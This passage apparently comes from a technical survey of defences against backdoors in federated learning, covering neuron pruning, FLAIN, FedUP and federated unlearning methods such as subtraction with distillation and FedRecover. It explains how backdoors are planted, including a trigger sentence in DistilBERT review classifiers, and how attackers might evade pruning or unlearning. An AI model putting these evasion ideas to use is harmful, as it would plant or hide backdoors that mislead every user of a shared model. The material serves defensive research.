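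They also compared the full procedure with Neural Cleanse, which they gave the test images as clean data:

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse: clean accuracy / ASR | Full procedure: clean accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.0% / 3.8% | 96.9% / 4.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.8% / 94.7% | 86.4% / 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% / 47.9% | 71.5% / 32.7% |

The comparison favoured Neural Cleanse in one respect, because Wu and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the one with the lowest ASR, a choice a real defender could not make. But the attacks may have been a poor match for the method. Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that makes the model classify images of every class as the target, whereas these backdoors only had to work on images of one class.

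Another new experiment, on MNIST, varied the number of malicious clients from one to all ten. As the number grew, pruning no longer identified the backdoor neurons. This may happen even if malicious clients report honestly, because the backdoor neurons are active on any poisoned images in their training data. The full procedure still removed most of the backdoor when more than half the clients were malicious. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the removal of extreme weights, which does not depend on client reports. The full procedure did worse on CIFAR-10, where four malicious clients in ten were enough to leave an average ASR of 33%.

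The defence takes little time compared with training. Pruning took about the same time on all three datasets because it needs only one exchange between the server and the clients. Fine-tuning took longer, but only a few rounds.

The 2020 version of the paper describes the CIFAR-10 network as having four convolutional layers, while the 2022 version names VGG11, a standard network with eight. The results for individual targets are identical in both, so they presumably come from the same experiment and one description is wrong. The difference matters because, on MNIST, removing extreme weights worked much less well in the larger network.

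### Attackers who expect pruning

Wu and colleagues considered three ways to evade the defence. A malicious client could rank the backdoor neurons as highly active, train the backdoor into neurons that it expects the server to keep, or remove extreme weights from its own model before submitting it. For the second attack, they assumed that the attacker knew in advance which neurons the server would delete. They report that none of the attacks made much difference when 10% of the clients were malicious, but they give no figures.

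They argue that an attacker who avoids large weights has to use dormant neurons, which the server prunes, while one who avoids dormant neurons needs large weights, which the server sets to zero. This is plausible for a small network, but it leaves out an attacker who avoids both by using moderate weights on neurons that the ordinary task needs. Pruning alone left most of the MNIST backdoors intact, so backdoors evidently end up on such neurons even when nobody is trying to evade the defence.

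The training conditions were also simpler than in most federations. Every experiment but one had only ten clients, and all ten took part in every round, so the attacker could reinforce the backdoor each time. The exception used 50 MNIST clients, five of them malicious, and the server selected between 5 and 25 at random per round. The defence worked about as well as in the other experiments. This is a useful check on random selection, but training a small digit classifier with 50 clients is still far from a deployment on millions of phones.

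### Later tests of pruning

Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, found that federated pruning reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.7% to 63.3% when there was no attack. It also failed to stop backdoor attacks. However, they pruned during training instead of afterwards. They also describe the server as pruning the neurons with larger average ranks, which would be the most active ones under the 2020 paper's numbering, so it is unclear how well their test represents the original method.

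*FLAIN* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2024) tested pruning without client votes. Four of the ten clients were malicious. The server found inactive neurons using clean labelled images, 60 per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 per class for the other datasets. It pruned the first fully connected layer after the convolutional layers. On MNIST and EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits), pruning reduced the ASR to 3% or less for every target. On CIFAR-10, the ASR after pruning was between 15% and 84% with IID data and at least 79% with non-IID data. On Fashion-MNIST with non-IID data, it was between 56% and 77%.

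The clients had no say in the pruning, so dishonest clients can't explain these failures. Better votes would therefore probably not have made Wu and colleagues' method work on harder tasks. Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *SCRUB-FL* that client-vote pruning deletes useful neurons and is vulnerable to attackers who spread the backdoor over many neurons. The accuracy lost on Fashion-MNIST supports the first point.

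FLAIN, Ding and colleagues' defence, also starts from inactive neurons, but it flips the sign of the change that training made to their weights instead of deleting the neurons. If training raised a weight from 0.2 to 0.5, pruning would set it to 0, whereas FLAIN subtracts the increase of 0.3 from the starting value and sets the weight to −0.1. The server does this for more and more neurons until clean accuracy drops by a set amount, at most 3.5 percentage points. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, where pruning had nearly failed, FLAIN reduced the ASR to about 2% and lowered clean accuracy by up to five points.

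A likely reason is that a pruned neuron only stops contributing to the attacker's label, while a reversed one can push the model away from that label, offsetting backdoor neurons the server missed. But FLAIN needs the server to hold clean data, a requirement Wu and colleagues tried to avoid by letting the clients vote.

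## What happens when backdoor and ordinary features share neurons?

Pruning works best if the backdoor has neurons of its own. Sometimes the same neurons respond to both the trigger and ordinary features, a problem known as *neuron entanglement*. The server then can't delete the backdoor without deleting something the model needs, whatever order it prunes in. Wu and colleagues attributed their failures on handwritten digits to shared neurons. Later defences try to avoid the problem by changing weights instead of deleting neurons, or by selecting neurons using a criterion other than activity.

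### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a model labels images as "bird" or "car" from two inputs. The input $f$ is 1 if the image shows feathers, $t$ is 1 if it contains the trigger, and both are otherwise 0. The model adds the outputs of two neurons, A and B, and answers "bird" if the sum is above 0.75. The attacker wants it to label cars with the trigger as birds. Here are two ways to build such a model:

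- **Separate neurons:** A = $f$ and B = $t$
- **Shared neurons:** A = B = $(f+t)/2$

The sum is $f+t$ in both versions, so they give the same answer for every image, but pruning affects them very differently. The table assumes equal numbers of clean birds and cars.

| | Separate: clean accuracy | Separate: ASR | Shared: clean accuracy | Shared: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
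| A deleted | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| B deleted | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

If the backdoor has its own neuron, B, that neuron is inactive on clean images, so the server deletes it first and removes the backdoor. If the backdoor and ordinary features share two neurons, deleting either one removes the backdoor but also makes the model label every bird as a car. A server that tolerates only a small loss of accuracy would undo the deletion, which restores the backdoor.

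The shared version can still be repaired. Each neuron has one weight for feathers and one for the trigger, so setting the two trigger weights to zero removes the backdoor and leaves the response to feathers unchanged. Editing individual weights can therefore work where deleting whole neurons can't. In a real network, though, the trigger reaches the model through the same pixels as everything else, so individual weights may also serve both tasks.

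### Why activity is only a proxy for harm

A neuron's activity on clean images reveals little about what it does when the trigger appears, so an attacker can train the backdoor neurons to respond to ordinary images as well. In the version with separate neurons, suppose B always outputs an extra 0.8 and the model subtracts 0.8 from the sum. The model's answers stay the same, but B's average activity on clean images is now 0.8, compared with 0.5 for A. The server deletes A first because it is less active, then stops because the model no longer recognises birds. Deleting B wouldn't have helped either, because the model would still subtract 0.8 and a bird would score only 0.2.

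In 2018, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built an attack on pruning that also relied on neurons active on clean images. The attack in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Federated Learning through Frequency Domain* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) likewise constrains the backdoor's neurons.

Low activity can also make a useful neuron look dispensable. Suppose birds make up a tenth of the images, and one neuron outputs 1 for birds and 0 for everything else. Its average activity is 0.1, so the server would delete it before a neuron that outputs 0.2 for every image and therefore can't help distinguish them. When clients vote on which neurons to delete, non-IID data makes this worse, because clients without bird images will all report the bird neuron as dormant.

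### Reversing weights instead of deleting neurons

FLAIN, the defence in which Ding and colleagues reverse the training of dormant neurons instead of deleting them, takes a weight that was $w_0$ before federated training and $w$ afterwards and sets it to

$$w^* = w_0 - (w - w_0) = 2w_0 - w$$

The server therefore has to save the layer's initial weights before the first round.

Reversal can help even when some of the backdoor's neurons are shared. Suppose an image of a car with the trigger gets one point towards "bird" from a dormant neuron and another from a neuron that also responds to feathers. Deleting the dormant neuron leaves one point, which is still above the threshold of 0.75. If the dormant neuron's weight started at 0, reversing it changes the neuron's contribution to −1, so the total is 0 and the model answers "car". Clean images barely change, because the dormant neuron hardly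 responds to them. This only works if at least some dormant neurons respond to the trigger.

The server chooses the neurons by setting a threshold just above the lowest average activity, and reverses the weights of every neuron below it. It then raises the threshold in steps of 0.0001 until the drop in clean accuracy reaches or exceeds a set limit. The printed algorithm then rescales the layer's weights to their original overall size and returns this model, not the one from the step before.

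For CIFAR-10, the server had 600 clean labelled images, so the largest limit, 3.5 percentage points, amounts to 21 more mistakes. Varying the number of images from 20 to 80 per class made little difference. But these images came from the benchmark's own validation data, so it is unclear how well FLAIN works if the server's images don't resemble the clients'.

Ding and colleagues ran the non-IID tests with a Dirichlet split (α = 0.5) and the distributed attack DBA. The backdoors made the CIFAR-10 model label aeroplanes as dogs, frogs or horses. The table compares FLAIN with pruning in the same layer.

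| Attacker's label | No defence: clean accuracy / ASR | Pruning: clean accuracy / ASR | FLAIN: clean accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 77.7% / 91.9% | 73.2% / 79.2% | 75.1% / 1.9% |
| Frog | 79.4% / 94.3% | 72.4% / 88.6% | 74.6% / 1.8% |
| Horse | 80.1% / 97.4% | 75.2% / 92.2% | 78.4% / 1.7% |

Pruning the least active neurons lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 to 7 points and hardly weakened the backdoor, so these neurons were evidently useful for ordinary images but not essential to the backdoor. FLAIN's success suggests that some of them did respond to the trigger, since reversing a neuron that stays inactive changes nothing. These results are consistent with a backdoor spread over both dormant and shared neurons. Confirming this would require deleting the neurons one at a time and measuring the effect on both tasks.

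With IID data, FLAIN reduced the ASR to 0.3% or less on CIFAR-10 and lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 to 2.6 points. Pruning also did better with IID data than with non-IID data, but the IID tests used a single complete trigger instead of DBA, so the data distribution may not be the only reason. On the three easier datasets, FLAIN kept the ASR below 4% in every non-IID test and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point.

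FLAIN did somewhat worse when the attacker poisoned fewer images. In a CIFAR-10 test with 20 clients, six of them malicious, reducing the share of poisoned images from 60% to 20% raised the ASR after the repair from 1.0% to 3.1%. The loss of clean accuracy grew from 0.9 to 5.0 points. Without a defence, poisoning 20% of the images still gave an ASR of 93%, so an attacker would lose little by choosing the lower rate.

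FLAIN's results may also depend on its choice to edit the first fully connected layer. In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that a backdoor can depend on this layer. They trained a clean five-layer network, trained a copy on poisoned images, and swapped layers between the two. The backdoor failed only when they replaced the poisoned network's first fully connected layer with the clean version, and moving the poisoned version into the clean network was enough to plant the backdoor there.

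Zhuang and colleagues found that backdoors in larger networks also depend on a few layers, sometimes in combination. A defence that always edits the same layer could therefore miss part of a backdoor. Even a defence that finds the right layer still has to deal with neurons there that the backdoor shares with ordinary features.

### Selecting neurons by sensitivity

A server could instead change the neurons' outputs and see how the model's labels change. In the network where the attacker made B more active, doubling A's output changes no labels, but doubling B's raises a car's score from 0 to 0.8, so the model labels every car as a bird. This test identifies B as the harmful neuron even though B is more active than A.

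Backdoor neurons can be unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights and biases, as Ding and colleagues also mention. Adversarial neuron pruning, a 2021 method for centrally trained models, uses this sensitivity to find them. It searches for the small changes that cause as many errors as possible on clean labelled images, then prunes the neurons that make the model fragile to those changes.

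Sensitivity is a more direct sign of harm than activity, but measuring it doesn't separate backdoor features from ordinary ones that share the same neurons. In the version with shared neurons, doubling either neuron changes no labels on clean images, so the test finds nothing. Even when the test does identify B, deleting B stops the model from recognising birds until it is fine-tuned. The search also needs clean labelled data, which many federated servers don't have.

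A more recent method for centralised models, *Contrastive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2025), generates pairs of inputs and looks for neurons that respond very differently to the two. It examines the batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals, and prunes about 1% of neurons. Removing fewer neurons should do less damage to ordinary behaviour, though removing even one shared neuron can still affect it.

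Methods like these may not work as well on federated models. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) tested CLP on models with centrally planted and federated backdoors. CLP prunes the channels that can most strongly amplify a change in their input. At high pruning rates, clean accuracy could fall drastically. The paper concludes that pruning alone may not work well in federated learning and that some protection during training is also necessary.

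### Comparing honest and malicious clients' weights

If the server already knows which clients are malicious, it can look for weights on which they disagree with everyone else. This is how Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025), in *FedUP*, select individual weights for pruning. The server averages the malicious clients' latest models and the honest clients' latest models separately. For each weight $j$, it then computes

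$$s_j = \left(\bar{w}_j^{\text{malicious}} - \bar{w}_j^{\text{honest}}\right)^2 \times |w_j^{\text{global}}|$$

where the global weight comes from the previous round. If the two groups' averages are 0.9 and 0.5 and the global weight is 0.5, the score is 0.4² × 0.5 = 0.08. The server sets the highest-scoring weights in each convolutional and fully connected layer to zero, in the average of the honest models. The remaining clients then train for a few rounds to restore accuracy.

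The formula above follows the paper's text, which measures a weight's importance by its absolute value, but the printed algorithm uses the signed weight. A global weight of −0.5 with the same disagreement would then score −0.08 and fall to the bottom of the list, although it may matter just as much to the backdoor. The paper doesn't make clear which version the experiments used.

Romandini and colleagues tested backdoors on a CIFAR-10 model with 5, 10 and 20 clients, of which 30% to 45% were malicious. The attackers added a small white square to a tenth of their images. FedUP reduced accuracy on the malicious data (here, the ASR) from 73–93% to 2–5%, within a percentage point of models retrained from scratch without the attackers. Clean accuracy fell by no more than two points, and recovery took one to three rounds, whereas full retraining took 23 to 56.

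The results were similar with IID and non-IID data (a Dirichlet split with α = 1), but the server pruned 10% to 12% of the weights with IID data and only 3% to 5% with non-IID data. When clients' data differs, honest and malicious changes overlap more, so heavy pruning does more damage. Romandini and colleagues report the best pruning rate for each setting, but in practice a server's operator would have to guess it. They propose estimating the rate from the similarity between clients' models. With their parameters, this gives about 5% for their non-IID data and 14% for their IID data, although they give the IID figure as about 10%.

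Comparing the groups does seem to help. When the attackers left and the server pruned nothing, 10 rounds of honest training did not fully remove the backdoor. Random pruning did not remove it either. Pruning weights chosen only by their size in the malicious models removed it, but recovery usually took 8 to 10 rounds because this also deleted weights that honest clients needed. NoT, which reverses the sign of every weight in the first layer, also removed the backdoor, but the model took 5 to 20 rounds to recover and sometimes did not regain its original accuracy.

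FedUP also reduced the effect of mislabelled training images on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST to about the level seen in a retrained model. Mistakenly treating one honest client as malicious lowered clean accuracy by at most two percentage points. In practice, finding the attackers is the larger obstacle. Under secure aggregation, the server can't compute the two averages that FedUP compares.

### Disrupting the model without selecting neurons

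Another response to entanglement is to weaken the backdoor without looking for its neurons. In Fed-CBE, Li and colleagues have clients periodically reset layers of the model, alternating between them, to break up backdoors that attackers have built over many rounds. Clients also train the model to spread its remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes. If it gives a car photograph 90% "car", 8% "bird" and 2% "ship", for example, the training pushes the last two towards 5% each. This weakens any bias towards the attacker's label, even if no one knows which label that is.

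Resetting layers also destroys useful knowledge, so clients restore it by training the model to imitate their own earlier models. Li and colleagues report attack success rates near zero in most settings on three datasets, without a loss of ordinary performance. However, a client's earlier models may already contain the backdoor, and imitating them could then bring some of it back.

### Which methods have faced an adaptive attacker?

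The client vote still relies on activity, but the clients measure it rather than the server. The table compares the vote with the two later federated methods that select neurons or weights.

| Method | What determines the selection | Who computes it | Backdoor attacks tested | Clean accuracy lost | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client vote, pruning only | Low activity on clients' images | Clients, combined by the server | Model replacement and DBA | 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, 5.3 on Fashion-MNIST | Three strategies, no figures published |
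| FLAIN | Low activity on the server's clean images | Server | Complete trigger and DBA | 0.5 to 5 points on CIFAR-10 | None |
| FedUP | Disagreement between honest and malicious clients, times weight size | Server | White square in the corner | 0 to 2 points on CIFAR-10 | None aimed at the pruning |

Of the three groups, only Wu and colleagues report testing their defence against attackers who expect it. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) warns that pruning may be less effective against attackers who plan for it. FLAIN would be an obvious target because it would have nothing useful to reverse if an attacker kept every backdoor neuron active on clean images.

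FedUP doesn't depend on activity, so that attack might not work against it. Its threat model allows attackers who fully know how the server combines the models, but the experiments used only standard attacks. Its weak point is probably timing, because the server compares models from a single round, and in the experiments the attackers were still submitting poisoned models in that round. If they had planted a durable backdoor earlier and then returned to honest training, their latest models might differ little from everyone else's, and FedUP would have almost nothing to select.

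## Can an identified attacker's contribution be removed after training?

FedUP works from a single round, but a server that has recorded each client's updates can go back to the first round and remove everything the attacker contributed. This is a form of *federated unlearning*, the removal of the influence of chosen clients, data or behaviours from a federated model without full retraining. Much of the field grew out of privacy laws such as the GDPR, which let people demand that a company erase their data, so its methods usually start with a named client to remove.

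Retraining from scratch without the attacker leaves nothing of its contribution in the model, but the remaining clients have to repeat the whole training. Researchers mostly use retraining as the standard for judging methods that avoid it.

### Subtracting the attacker's updates

*Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that runs entirely on the server. The server subtracts the attacker's past updates from the final global model. This damages the model, so the server restores its accuracy by distillation, training it to imitate the outputs of the global model from before the subtraction.

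Suppose that all $N$ clients take part in every round and count equally. If the attacker, $a$, sent the update $\Delta_t^a$ in round $t$, the repaired model after $T$ rounds is

$$w' = w_T - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t^a + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t$$

The server can compute the first two terms but not the last, which Wu and colleagues call the *skew*. The skew is the effect that the attacker's presence had on the other clients' updates.

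The formula treats the attacker as a client that took part in every round but always sent an update of zero. Wu and colleagues also considered leaving the attacker out of each average. The recorded changes to the global model would then have to be multiplied by $N/(N-1)$, an 11% increase with ten clients, and the skew would grow too.

The server doesn't need to keep every update for this. A running total for each client is enough.

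### Why subtraction is inexact

A second round of the model-replacement example shows where the skew comes from. Ten clients train a model with a single parameter, which starts at 0. One client is an attacker who wants to move it to 1. The best value for the nine honest clients is 0, so if the parameter moves, each of them sends an update that would bring it halfway back.

| Round | Value before | Each honest update | Attacker's update | Value after |
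|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

The attacker's updates add up to 14.5, so the server subtracts 1.45 from the final value of 1 and gets −0.45. Without the attacker, the value would have stayed at 0. The honest clients sent −0.5 in round 2 only because the attacker had moved the parameter. The subtraction removes the attacker's updates but not the honest clients' response to them, which leaves the value 0.45 too low.

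In a real network the error grows over many rounds, because each honest update depends on all the earlier ones. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) ran a very similar calculation as a control in *FedRecover*. Starting from the initial model, they applied only the honest clients' stored updates, unchanged. After 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, the resulting models did little better than random guessing.

Subtracting the attacker's updates doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is removed, although Wu and colleagues claim it does because only those updates could have planted it. The honest updates that remain were responses to a backdoored model, and a neural network's behaviour isn't simply the sum of each update's effects. In the example, the leftover error happens to point away from the attacker's value, but nothing ensures this for every weight in a network.

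### Using a backdoored model as the teacher

The server now has a damaged model, the *student*, and the old backdoored model, the *teacher*. It runs the same images through both and trains the student to match the teacher's outputs by minimising

$$L = \tau^2\sum_x \mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(z_{\text{teacher}}(x)/\tau)\,\big\|\,\sigma(z_{\text{student}}(x)/\tau)\big)$$

$z$ stands for a model's raw scores for each class, $\sigma$ turns them into probabilities, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Raising the temperature $\tau$ makes the probabilities more even. For example, scores of 4 for "truck", 2 for "car" and 0 for "ship" give about 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 1, but 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 2. The second set gives the student a clearer signal that this truck looks more like a car than a ship. The server needs images for this, but they can be unlabeled.

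The damaged model (the student) can be repaired by training it to copy the backdoored model (the teacher), as long as none of the server's images contain the trigger. On those images, the teacher gives the same outputs as a normal model, so the student has no examples from which to learn the backdoor.

The backdoor can transfer to the student if the trigger appears in the server's data. Wu and colleagues added backdoor images to the distillation data for MNIST and repeated the experiment ten times. The student stayed clean as long as these images made up less than 10% of the data. They argue that semantic triggers are far rarer than that in practice, since only 21 of 6,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 show suitable striped cars.

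This is reassuring for pixel triggers, the only kind they used in their image experiments. But a semantic backdoor could also spread through images that resemble the trigger. The student would copy any mistakes the teacher makes on ordinary cars, which are the mistakes BaFFLe looks for. An attacker might also be able to place trigger images on the public websites from which the server collects its data.

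### How well subtraction and distillation work

Wu and colleagues used ten clients with IID data, one of them malicious from the first round. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, averaged over five runs. For the IMDB and Yelp reviews, the trigger was a harmless sentence such as "I have never seen a movie like this".

| Data and network | Before repair | Retrained | Distillation only, from a random model | After subtraction | After subtraction and distillation |
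|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 98.9 / 98.9 | 98.7 / 0.3 | 98.7 / 0.5 | 93.6 / 0.1 | 98.7 / 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG9 | 92.1 / 98.9 | 92.4 / 0.0 | 91.7 / 0.2 | 25.9 / 0.0 | 91.9 / 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 84.1 / 96.2 | 84.3 / 3.8 | 78.6 / 1.7 | 32.9 / 0.0 | 84.8 / 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 78.3 / 94.7 | 77.8 / 4.3 | 72.8 / 7.2 | 26.6 / 0.0 | 79.1 / 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 78.8 / 86.9 | 77.8 / 4.9 | 68.4 / 14.7 | 37.3 / 0.0 | 79.4 / 4.4 |
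| GTSRB, AlexNet | 99.7 / 96.0 | 99.6 / 0.0 | 98.3 / 7.5 | 11.2 / 0.0 | 99.2 / 0.0 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 92.4 / 100 | 92.4 / 8.9 | 88.1 / 12.3 | 91.6 / 5.6 | 92.9 / 7.5 |
| Yelp, DistilBERT | 61.4 / 100 | 61.9 / 0.2 | 58.0 / 0.2 | 51.6 / 0.5 | 61.8 / 0.4 |

The final models are about as good as retrained ones. In every row, clean accuracy is at most half a percentage point lower than after retraining, and the ASR is at most 0.2 points higher. On IMDB, the retrained model has an ASR of 8.9% even though it was trained without the attacker's data, because it misclassifies some negative reviews as positive. The final model's ASR of 7.5% is therefore not evidence that part of the backdoor remains.

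The ASRs of zero after subtraction are weaker evidence than they seem, because a traffic-sign model with a clean accuracy of 11% would probably not reliably give the attacker's label either. The results of further training by honest clients are better evidence that subtraction weakens the backdoor. After that training, the ASR was still between 76% and 100% without subtraction, but below 8% when subtraction came first, as in the repair step of *Never Too Late*.

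The distillation-only results suggest that distillation would have removed much of the backdoor without subtraction. Subtraction mainly gives the student model a better starting point, which raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6 to 11 points.

Retraining took the longest. Subtraction followed by more federated training took somewhat less time. Distillation on the server took far less time than either and required no work from the clients.

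These conditions were favourable, however, because the distillation images came from the same source as the clients' images and the server had as many of them as one client held. A real server's public data would probably differ more from the clients' data. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning an MNIST model on 1,000 clean labelled images worked much worse when the mix of digits didn't match the clients' data, and distillation may have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues did vary the clients' own data, using Dirichlet splits of MNIST with parameters from 0.1 to 1, and the final ASR stayed below 0.2%.

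They also compared unlearning with other methods, including pruning by client vote, which Wu and Zhu had helped develop. On CIFAR-10, unlearning lowered the ASR by 94 points and pruning lowered it by 55. But only the unlearning method was given the attacker's identity.

### What happens if the server misses an attacker

Wu and colleagues leave detecting attackers to other methods, but they tested what happens if detection is incomplete. In one MNIST experiment, four attackers each planted a quarter of a DBA trigger. Unlearning one attacker removed that attacker's piece, but the complete trigger still worked, even after distillation. Unlearning two of the four stopped it.

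In another experiment, the four attackers each used a different trigger to make the model label a 6 as a 1, 2, 3 or 4. Subtracting the first attacker's updates left the other three backdoors intact, but distillation then greatly weakened them. This again suggests that distillation can remove backdoors even when the attackers haven't been identified, though the surviving DBA trigger shows that it isn't reliable.

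### Estimating what honest clients would have sent

Cao and colleagues try to correct the skew instead of repairing the damage it causes. In FedRecover, the server stores every global model and every client's update. Once it knows the attackers, it returns to the initial model and repeats the training without them, but it estimates most of the honest updates itself:

$$\hat\Delta_t^k = \bar\Delta_t^k + H_t^k\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

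Bars mark values stored from the original training, and hats mark values during recovery. The matrix $H_t^k$ describes how client $k$'s update changes when the global model changes.

In the two-round example, an honest client's update falls by 0.5 when the parameter rises by 1, so $H$ is −0.5. In round 2, the parameter's original value was 1, its recovered value is 0, and the stored update was −0.5. The estimated update is −0.5 + (−0.5)(0 − 1) = 0, exactly what the client would have sent without the attacker.

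For a network with a million parameters, $H$ would have a trillion entries, so the server only approximates its effect, using rounds in which it has both a stored update and a fresh one from the same client. To supply the fresh updates, the remaining clients train normally in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that and in the last five. The server also requests a real update from a client if the estimate contains an unusually large value. On MNIST, the fixed schedule alone takes up 222 of 2,000 rounds, so the clients can save at most about 89% of their work.

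In a test with 40 malicious clients out of 100, the backdoor had an attack success rate of 100%. FedRecover and retraining both reduced it to 1% with a clean accuracy of 93%, but FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work. It also matched retraining on clothing images, shopping records and data from phone sensors. These experiments all used small networks, so it is unclear how accurate FedRecover's estimates would be in a large one.

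The saving also depends on how clients would otherwise retrain. In the standard comparison, each client processed only one small batch per round. When clients processed 50 batches per round, retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover, but more than 30 times as much computation.

Cao and colleagues prove that the recovered model stays close to the retrained one under certain conditions. If each estimated update is off by at most $M$, the distance between the two models eventually stays below

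$$\frac{\eta M}{1-\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards in every direction. The proof assumes that the server has identified every attacker and that the loss has a single minimum. Neural networks don't meet the second condition, so the experiments are the better evidence.

An attacker the server misses can attack again whenever the server asks clients for real updates. Cao and colleagues tested this with attackers who boost their updates more to make up for those who were caught. If the server finds 15 of 20 attackers, for example, the other five boost their updates four times as much. The attack success rate stayed low on MNIST. But the server was using an average that discards the 20 highest and 20 lowest values of each parameter, which may have stopped a handful of attackers even without FedRecover.

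### Asking the client to reverse its own training

*Federated Unlearning* (Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues, 2022) presents a method meant to avoid storing updates. It is intended for hospitals and banks, where a client may leave and ask the others to forget its data. The departing client does most of the unlearning itself. It reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on its data instead of lowering it.

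This needs a limit. The usual loss for a classifier has no maximum, and a client that kept raising it would end up with a useless model. The client therefore solves

$$\max_w F_i(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert w-w_{\text{ref}}\rVert_2\le\delta$$

where $F_i$ is the loss on its own data and $w_{\text{ref}}$ is the average of the other clients' latest models. The client can work out this average from the global model and its own. If ten clients' values for a parameter average 0.5 and the departing client's value is 1.4, the other nine average (5 − 1.4)/9 = 0.4. With only this parameter and a $\delta$ of 0.2, the client could move it anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6. Halimi and colleagues set $\delta$ to a third of the average distance between $w_{\text{ref}}$ and a random model. The remaining clients then train the result for a few rounds.

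In the tests, the departing client had put a pixel trigger on 66% or 80% of its images. With five clients on MNIST, one round of further training gave a clean accuracy of 95.3% and an attack success rate of 11.4%. Retraining took more than five rounds to reach similar results. The clients sent 167 MB to reach a clean accuracy of 98.13%, compared with 453 MB for retraining. The largest saving on any dataset was a factor of 24.

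This procedure is sensible for an honest hospital but dangerous if the departing client is an attacker, because the model that client returns becomes the starting point for everyone else. The attacker could return a backdoored model without needing to boost an update to get it accepted. The server could check that the returned model is within the permitted distance of the other clients' average, but a backdoored model might pass this check.

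*FedQUIT* (2024) also has the departing client do the unlearning, by distillation on its own device. It needs no stored updates or public data, but it also depends on the client's honesty.

### Resetting the parameters that carry the data

A more recent method, from *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (Balordi, Stella and colleagues, 2025), edits the final model directly. It resets the parameters that reveal the most about whether the model learned from a particular dataset, and then the remaining clients train the model briefly.

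The method finds these parameters using the curvature of the loss, meaning how steeply the loss rises when a parameter moves away from its trained value. If most of a parameter's curvature comes from the departing client's data, removing that data would greatly change how tightly training fixes the parameter. Suppose the client's data accounts for 6 of 8 units of curvature for one parameter and 1 of 20 for another. The first parameter contains much more information about the client, so it is the better one to reset.

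Balordi and colleagues report that the method neutralised a backdoor and was faster than retraining. Accuracy was about 0.8 relative to that of retrained models, a larger loss than in Wu and colleagues' experiments, although the tests differed. The server doesn't have to store old updates, but clients must send it curvature statistics. An attacker could presumably protect a backdoor by sending false statistics for the weights the backdoor uses.

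### A harm to remove, or a test of forgetting?

Papers on federated unlearning treat backdoors in two ways. Cao and colleagues want to undo a backdoor attack, while Halimi and colleagues use a backdoor as a marker to test whether a model has forgotten one client. This is otherwise hard to tell, because most clients' data looks much alike. If that client alone trains the model to respond to a trigger, a researcher can check whether the response disappears after unlearning.

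Such a marker works only if a model trained without the client fails the test. Halimi and colleagues also tried images flipped left to right, but dropped that test because, on CIFAR-10, a retrained model that had never seen the flipped images classified 71% of them correctly, about the same as for ordinary images. They chose a backdoor because it is easy to distinguish from everything else in the model, whereas a real attacker wants a backdoor that is hard to distinguish.

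The "attacker" in this kind of test is also a known client that follows instructions. A low ASR therefore shows only that the procedure can remove a conspicuous behaviour with that client's help, not that the server could find an unknown attacker or deal with one who refuses to cooperate. If the defender doesn't know who planted a backdoor, they must first find the trigger or unlearn the backdoor without it.

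A low ASR also doesn't prove that the model has forgotten the client's data. In Wu and colleagues' method, the teacher has also learned from the attacker's ordinary images, and the student imitates the teacher on everything except the trigger. Balordi and colleagues warn that distilled models often inherit signs of which data the teacher was trained on, and can pass one test while still retaining that information. This matters a lot if a client has a legal right to be forgotten, though little if the aim is to stop an attack.

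### Records, secure aggregation and the attacker's help

The table shows what three of the methods require. The results come from different experiments, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | What the server must keep | Whose help it needs | Clean accuracy / ASR | Saving compared with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction and distillation | Each client's total update, plus unlabelled data | Nobody's | 84.8% / 2.2% (CIFAR-10, VGG16) | All client work |
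| FedRecover | All updates and global models | The remaining clients', in about one round in nine | 93% / 1% (MNIST) | 88% of client work |
| Reversed training | No old updates | The departing client's, then the others' | 95.3% / 11.4% (MNIST, after one round) | 63% to 96% of communication |

Cao and colleagues estimate that FedRecover's records would take up about 100 TB for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds, even with a small neural network. Keeping only a total for each client reduces this, but ten million phones with a 10 MB model would still require 100 TB.

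The records are also a privacy risk. According to Halimi and colleagues, practical systems keep client updates only briefly for this reason. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that someone who broke into the server after training would find the whole history there.

With secure aggregation, the server can't keep these records. The survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024) lists the ability to tell clients' updates apart as a requirement for subtraction. In the two-round example, a server using secure aggregation would receive only the totals, 10 and 0. Even if the attacker were later identified, the server couldn't determine that the attacker had sent 14.5.

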